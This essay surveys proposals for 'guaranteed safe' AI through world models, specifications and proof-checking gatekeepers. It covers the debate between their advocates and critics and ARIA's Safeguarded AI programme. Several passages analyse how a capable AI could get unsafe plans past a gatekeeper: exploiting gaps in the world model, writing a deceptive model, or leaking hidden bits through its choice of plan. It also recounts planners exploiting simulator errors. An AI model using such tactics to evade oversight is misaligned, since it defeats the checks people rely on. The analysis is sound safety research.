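Engineers can list most of what a braking car might do, but an AI system that makes its own plans may do things nobody listed. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot establish that such a system is safe. Above some level of risk, they want its developers to supply a certificate, as engineers do for the tank and the aircraft. Their proposal has three components:

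- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model.

For the water tank, these are the equation for the level, the condition $0 \le x \le m$, and the theorem prover. The certificate can also be weaker than a proof of safety, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm.

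This approach doesn't require anyone to understand the AI. In one version, the AI submits each plan with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small trusted program called a gatekeeper checks the proof before allowing the plan. This resembles Simplex, with the AI as the advanced controller. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, a requirement that is very hard to meet for driverless cars.

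Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a world model that is occasionally wrong. If the chance of an error is at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan the verifier has approved for $n$ steps stays safe with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 864,000 a day. With $\epsilon$ at one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 42% chance of a safe day. To guarantee 99.9%, $\epsilon$ has to be about one in a billion. To support that figure with 95% confidence by testing alone, the model would have to run for about eight years without an error.

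### Six grades of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions are implicit in the AI's training data and design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature |
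| 3 | Causal models, perhaps written with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models that someone has proved to be sound simplifications of the fundamental laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

Few useful specifications hold in every possible world, as Level 5 requires. "The controller never commands more than 1 litre per second" holds because it concerns only the controller's output, but "the tank never overflows" can fail if someone adds water with a hose.

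A single system can mix levels, with strict models of its own hardware and looser ones of the people around it. The paper puts hand-written models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5, which seems too high. Nobody derived the braking car's 8 m/s² from fundamental physics, so even a careful model of that kind belongs at level 3.

For systems too complex to model by hand, the paper suggests learning a world model from data. A learning program would keep many theories, weight each by how well it explains the data, and act cautiously where they disagree. Calculating the weights exactly is usually infeasible, but approximations improve with more computing. More computing only improves the weights of the theories under consideration, however, so if none of them includes a force that begins at higher speeds, the program can be very confident and wrong.

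*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model together with an abstraction, a simpler version of the model that can be formally analysed. It cites work in which researchers measured the error between a model and its abstraction. Such measurements reveal little about states the agent has not visited.

### Dickson's case against strong guarantees

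Tegmark and Omohundro proposed an earlier, bolder version of the idea in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that building AI to satisfy provable requirements would soon be feasible, and that no other path guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. In 2024 Andrew Dickson replied to both papers that such guarantees would not arrive in the near term for the most important threats.

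One of his examples is the Perseverance rover. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped it land on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one estimate Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave about four fifths of the risk.

The example slightly understates what the field can do. The proofs about ACAS X and about the small robot that stops before an obstacle include equations of motion, so they have some bearing on physical outcomes. But they involve only a few variables, and Dickson is mainly concerned with much larger systems.

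Tegmark and Omohundro suggested DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make dangerous sequences. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need the body's starting state. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so at that rate a whole brain would produce about a million times as much.

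More precise measurement helps little when a system is chaotic, meaning that small differences grow exponentially. If errors double every second, an error the width of an atom ($10^{-10}$ metres) grows to a metre in 33 seconds. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only ten seconds to the forecast.

### Conservative models

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, replies that a guarantee can rest on a vague model instead of an exact simulation, as long as the model includes everything the real system might do. For example, someone can prove that a temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. This approach worked for the faulty valve, and it answers the claim that a proof always needs complete initial conditions.

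The method does not remove the difficulty with chaos, because the set of possible states grows as fast as the errors do. Ammann accepts this and recommends the method for domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics.

Ammann also applies the idea to viruses. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the virus only if no pair could let it into a cell. This cautious test would reject some useful gene therapies, but it would take far less work than simulating a body.

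The check is conservative only if its model includes the relevant biology. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a check that covered only proteins could approve an influenza virus. Ammann's model of a small patch of membrane could include the sugars, but the modeler has to know to add them. Even then, the check would cover infection but not other kinds of harm, such as crop disease.

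Omohundro's answer to the same objection is simpler. The synthesis machine would make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board, and the proof would show that no one can bypass the list. That proof is much more plausible because it is about software and tamper-resistant hardware. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and the machine could not make a new sequence until the board had approved it.

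Ammann's example of a useful simplification is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its developers trained it in simulation, where they used three extra springs to represent the bat's soft rubber, the hardest part to model. The robot played well enough to beat many people. Ammann acknowledges that nobody had a certified bound on the springs' error. The developers could do without one because a mistake in table tennis only loses a point.

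### Does knowing the laws of physics help?

Dickson wrote that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules. Omohundro disagrees about physics. He holds that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary experience, up to energies of about $10^{11}$ electronvolts. A chemical bond involves fewer than 10 electronvolts. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly call our best theories completely accurate in certain domains.

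Even if this is right, it would not have helped the car on the wet road. The laws of physics are the same on wet and dry roads. The car hit the wall because its model had the wrong braking rate, which depends on the water, the rubber and the dirt, and someone has to measure those.

The laws are also too detailed to use directly. An exact quantum description of $n$ particles with two states each takes $2^n$ numbers. For 300 particles that is about $10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the discussion after Dickson's essay, one participant who agreed with Omohundro about the laws noted that supercomputers could not yet calculate an oxygen nucleus from the theory of quarks. He argued that this doesn't matter, because physicists know how each level of theory approximates the one below and what it leaves out. Another replied that engineers choose their approximations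 case by case and calibrate them by experiment, so someone who knew only the fundamental theory could not predict how water freezes under pressure.

The second view describes engineering practice better. Omohundro points out that every engineering discipline has precise models of its domain. But the equations in an engineering handbook contain measured coefficients, and engineers add safety margins because they don't fully trust the equations. This approach works very well for many structures. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the observed failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. That improvement didn't require particle physics.

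Physical laws set limits even in states that nobody has tested, but often not the limits that a safety proof requires. For example, they give a maximum for the force a tyre can exert, whereas a safety proof for the car requires a minimum, and the laws give no useful one.

### Has the problem only moved?

In response to Omohundro's (2024) *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, Jobst Heitzig asked what a proof about a model can guarantee if every model is somewhat wrong. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes the same point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that having a world model and a verifier doesn't solve the problem because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches the world, and he would rather people spent the time working out directly what could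 go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and this is an advantage, because nobody can measure or monitor an unstated assumption. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and if it is, a developer who claimed to have proved a system safe will have promised more than one who claimed only to have tested it.

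Moving a problem can also make it easier. If the braking car has a safety filter, an engineer can ask a question about the brakes instead of asking whether a huge neural network ever drives into the wall, and the question about the brakes is much easier to answer. For a chatbot, the replacement question would be how people might react to anything it writes, which is at least as hard as the original. Ammann doesn't propose the method for chatbots.

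The 2024 paper's second reply is that AI is most dangerous if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires an accurate model of the world, so accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker and a verifier need different models. A burglar needs to know of only one window that opens, while whoever certifies the house has to know about all of them. The AI's knowledge may also be spread through its weights in a form that no verifier can use.

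Hatfield-Dodds has also said that monitoring for anomalies is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That objection holds for an unconditional guarantee, but the certificates in this field depend on conditions, and a runtime monitor checks some of those conditions.

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and hardware that reveals tampering. These could show that a car runs the certified software on the certified chip, but not that its brake pads have worn down.

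The two sides disagree less than it seems. Ammann writes that the approach suits tasks such as managing power grids and supply chains, but is less suited to problems that depend on how individual people behave. Dickson expects formal methods to keep improving cars and drones. Hatfield-Dodds objects that supporters describe narrow, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow certificates could together make the world more resistant to a dangerous AI, for instance by making infrastructure harder to attack, though this wouldn't certify that the AI itself is safe.

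A bet on a lock may settle a small part of the argument. One of the projects suggested in Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024) is a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail, and a supporter accepted, staking $1,000 against his $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no verified design or nobody has made at least three copies of the lock. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. A lock is a good test because it is small and has no people inside it, but the participants saw that defining "pick" would still be much of the work.

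### Planners that find the model's mistakes

A planner that searches for the best result in a model will often find the places where the model is wrong, whereas a tank controller does no such search of the equation $x' = f$. In the 1990s Robert Feldt used an evolutionary program to design controllers that brake landing aircraft. Some of them applied forces so large that the number overflowed to zero in the simulator, which therefore rated the landings as perfectly gentle.

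Learned simulators have the same weakness. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs, then trained a player entirely inside the imitation. The player learned movements that stopped the imitated monsters from firing. At the imitation's most predictable setting, the player survived for an average of 2,086 time steps there but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player that moved at random.

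Ha and Schmidhuber then made the imitation more random, so that such tricks worked less reliably.

| Randomness of the imitation | Steps survived in the imitation | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

This supports Ammann's case for models that allow for error, but beyond a certain point more randomness made the player worse. The researchers found the best setting only because they could test their players in the real game, where failure was harmless.

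Picking the plan that looks safest favours plans whose safety the model overestimates. Suppose a model misjudges each plan's safety margin by up to a metre in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. For a plan picked at random, the average error is zero. But if a planner picks the safest-looking of 100 plans that are in fact equally safe, the model will have overestimated its margin by 98 centimetres on average.

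A proof that allows for any error of up to a metre covers the worst plan as well as the average one, so it holds whichever plan the planner chooses, as long as the error stays within a metre everywhere the planner might go. This is a strong argument for certificates over average test scores when the planner is capable. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that a world model's safety cannot be inferred from its predictive accuracy alone.

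Repeated attempts increase the risk. If a gatekeeper wrongly approves one unsafe plan in a thousand, and an AI submits a thousand unsafe plans, there is a 63% chance that the gatekeeper approves at least one, assuming its errors are independent. An AI whose understanding of the world is better than the gatekeeper's model would not need so many attempts. It could choose a plan that causes harm through something the model leaves out, and its proof would still be valid.

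*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recommends halting a system whenever its predictions extrapolate into unsafe states. This is sensible, but it works only if the system can detect that it is extrapolating. The certifier that approved an unsafe plan because of a faulty smoothness bound had no indication of the error.

Ammann suggests limiting what an untrusted AI can do with its choice of plan by having the gatekeeper demand a proof that a solution is both correct and unique. The AI could then either give that answer or decline, so each response could carry at most one bit of hidden information. This suits some mathematical problems, but control problems usually have many acceptable answers, as the tank does. Engineers would have to add a rule that picks one, such as always using the largest permitted flow. At ten decisions a second, one bit each would still add up to 108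 kilobytes a day.

### A world that responds

Engineers fit a model to the world as it was before the AI began to act. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they get used to them. A safety estimate from the early months would then no longer hold. They say developers should assume such changes will occur.

This can happen on power grids, one of the domains that Ammann recommends, without anyone misbehaving. Suppose an AI schedules the charging of an electric car for the hour when demand is lowest. For one car drawing 7 kilowatts, it is safe to treat demand as fixed. If a million owners use the same AI, their cars add 7 gigawatts to demand in that hour, about the output of seven large power stations, and demand may no longer be low. Certifying each car separately would miss this, just as certifying each taxi separately would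 have missed the problem of many driverless taxis asking for help at once during the San Francisco blackout.

The obvious repair is to include the response in the model. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining a set of possible reactions and proving safety for all of them, which avoids having to predict what anyone will do. But in the motorway example, a set that included everything other drivers could do ruled out driving. A smaller set relies on an assumption about how people behave, and the AI's own success may change that behaviour.

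### Models that nobody can read

AI may make world models hard to trust, but it might also help people write better ones. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model, point out contradictions and produce surprising examples for experts to consider, much as they already help programmers. Dickson thought AI would help with proofs but saw little evidence that it would help with models.

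Progress on proofs has been very fast, and checking them is simple. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, says that the checker takes just 300 lines of Python, so people can trust a proof too long for anyone to read.

A proof checker does not test whether the model is accurate. If an AI writes 10,000 equations for a chemical plant and gets one wrong, a proof based on them can pass every check. The equations can even make safety too easy to prove, as with the tank with a very faulty valve, where the model had no runs left that could violate the safety property.

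There is still little evidence about formal models written by AI. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, describes a case study in which GPT-5 (2025) usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but whether their meaning was correct remained unresolved. Newer AI systems are surely better at this, but reading a formal model more carefully can't reveal whether a valve sticks in cold weather.

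People can still test a model they cannot read by checking that it reproduces past accidents, that it allows at least one possible run, and that its predictions match new measurements. These tests can expose errors, but an AI trying to get a dangerous plan approved could write a model that passes them. For that reason, Ammann opposes fully automating the work and wants human experts to remain able to audit the result. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that for complex systems such as people, a readable model may be less accurate than an unreadable one.

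### Proofs about software

AI has reduced the effort of writing proofs about software enough to change what engineers attempt. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 27 person-years. It also describes a team that used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

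Ammann also cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, in which off-the-shelf AI models had to write code and prove that it met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark reports the same figures and adds that the success rate for automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in one year.

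These valuable results concern software. A program's instructions have exact definitions, so a proof about them needs far fewer assumptions about the outside world. Similar proofs could remove programming errors from a car's brake controller, but they would not establish how well the car brakes.

The main public programme for Guaranteed Safe AI, Safeguarded AI, has moved in the same direction. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave it £59 million. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade people that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding for the applied part.

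In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to train specialised AI. David "davidad" Dalrymple, then its director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI was improving so fast that it would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million for that work went to software tools for writing models and checking proofs. ARIA later cancelled a second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, though existing projects could finish, and shifted the applied work towards cybersecurity.

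Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives another reason in the revised plan of May 2026: international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million. Its longer-term aims still include power grids and supply chains, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

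Its output so far is mostly groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on the mathematics of a common language for world models, specifications and certificates. The physical application ARIA features most prominently is pharmaceutical supply chains, where a team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes, and is now working with companies to turn the models into products.

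ARIA's programme began with AI in the physical world but now expects its earliest results in software, where its critics always thought formal methods worked best. This change doesn't show that certificates for physical systems are impossible, and ARIA doesn't say they are. Ammann also agrees with the critics about what would still have to be trusted, writing that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

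### Robots with a success rate

For robots run by large general-purpose AI models, engineers still rely mainly on tests. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of such robots, explains that the models are too opaque for much formal inspection. A test typically yields a success rate. For example, it might show that a factory robot picks and packs car parts correctly 96% of the time.

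That would be an impressive result for a general-purpose robot, but it measures task success rather than safety. A robot can drop a part without hurting anyone, or pack it correctly after swinging its arm close to someone's head. The success rate also doesn't limit how bad the outcome can be in the remaining 4% of cases. If failures are independent, a robot with this rate has only a 13% chance of completing 50 tasks in a row.

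Researchers have begun to add formal checks to such robots. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes RoboGuard, which uses a trusted language model to turn general safety rules into specific logical conditions for the robot's surroundings. A program then alters any plan that violates those conditions. Another system, SafeGate, rejects unsafe commands before the robot's AI writes any code, and checks conditions such as when to abort. These checks can stop a plan that sends the robot through a doorway where someone is standing, but only if the robot has detected that person. The survey finds that checking only a program's code, or whether it runs, overstates how well the program works in the physical world.

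According to *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, adding formal guarantees to robots after training remains difficult. One reason is that the models' uncertainty estimates are poor, so a fallback controller may not take over in time. The added checks also tend to become less reliable in the same unfamiliar conditions where the robot performs poorly.

Physical limits avoid some of these problems. Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of "harm" is inevitably incomplete, and proposes safety bounds that hold whatever the software does. One such bound is a motor too weak to injure anyone, like the overflow pipe on the tank. Certifying it requires no model of the AI, but many car parts would be too heavy for a robot with such weak motors.
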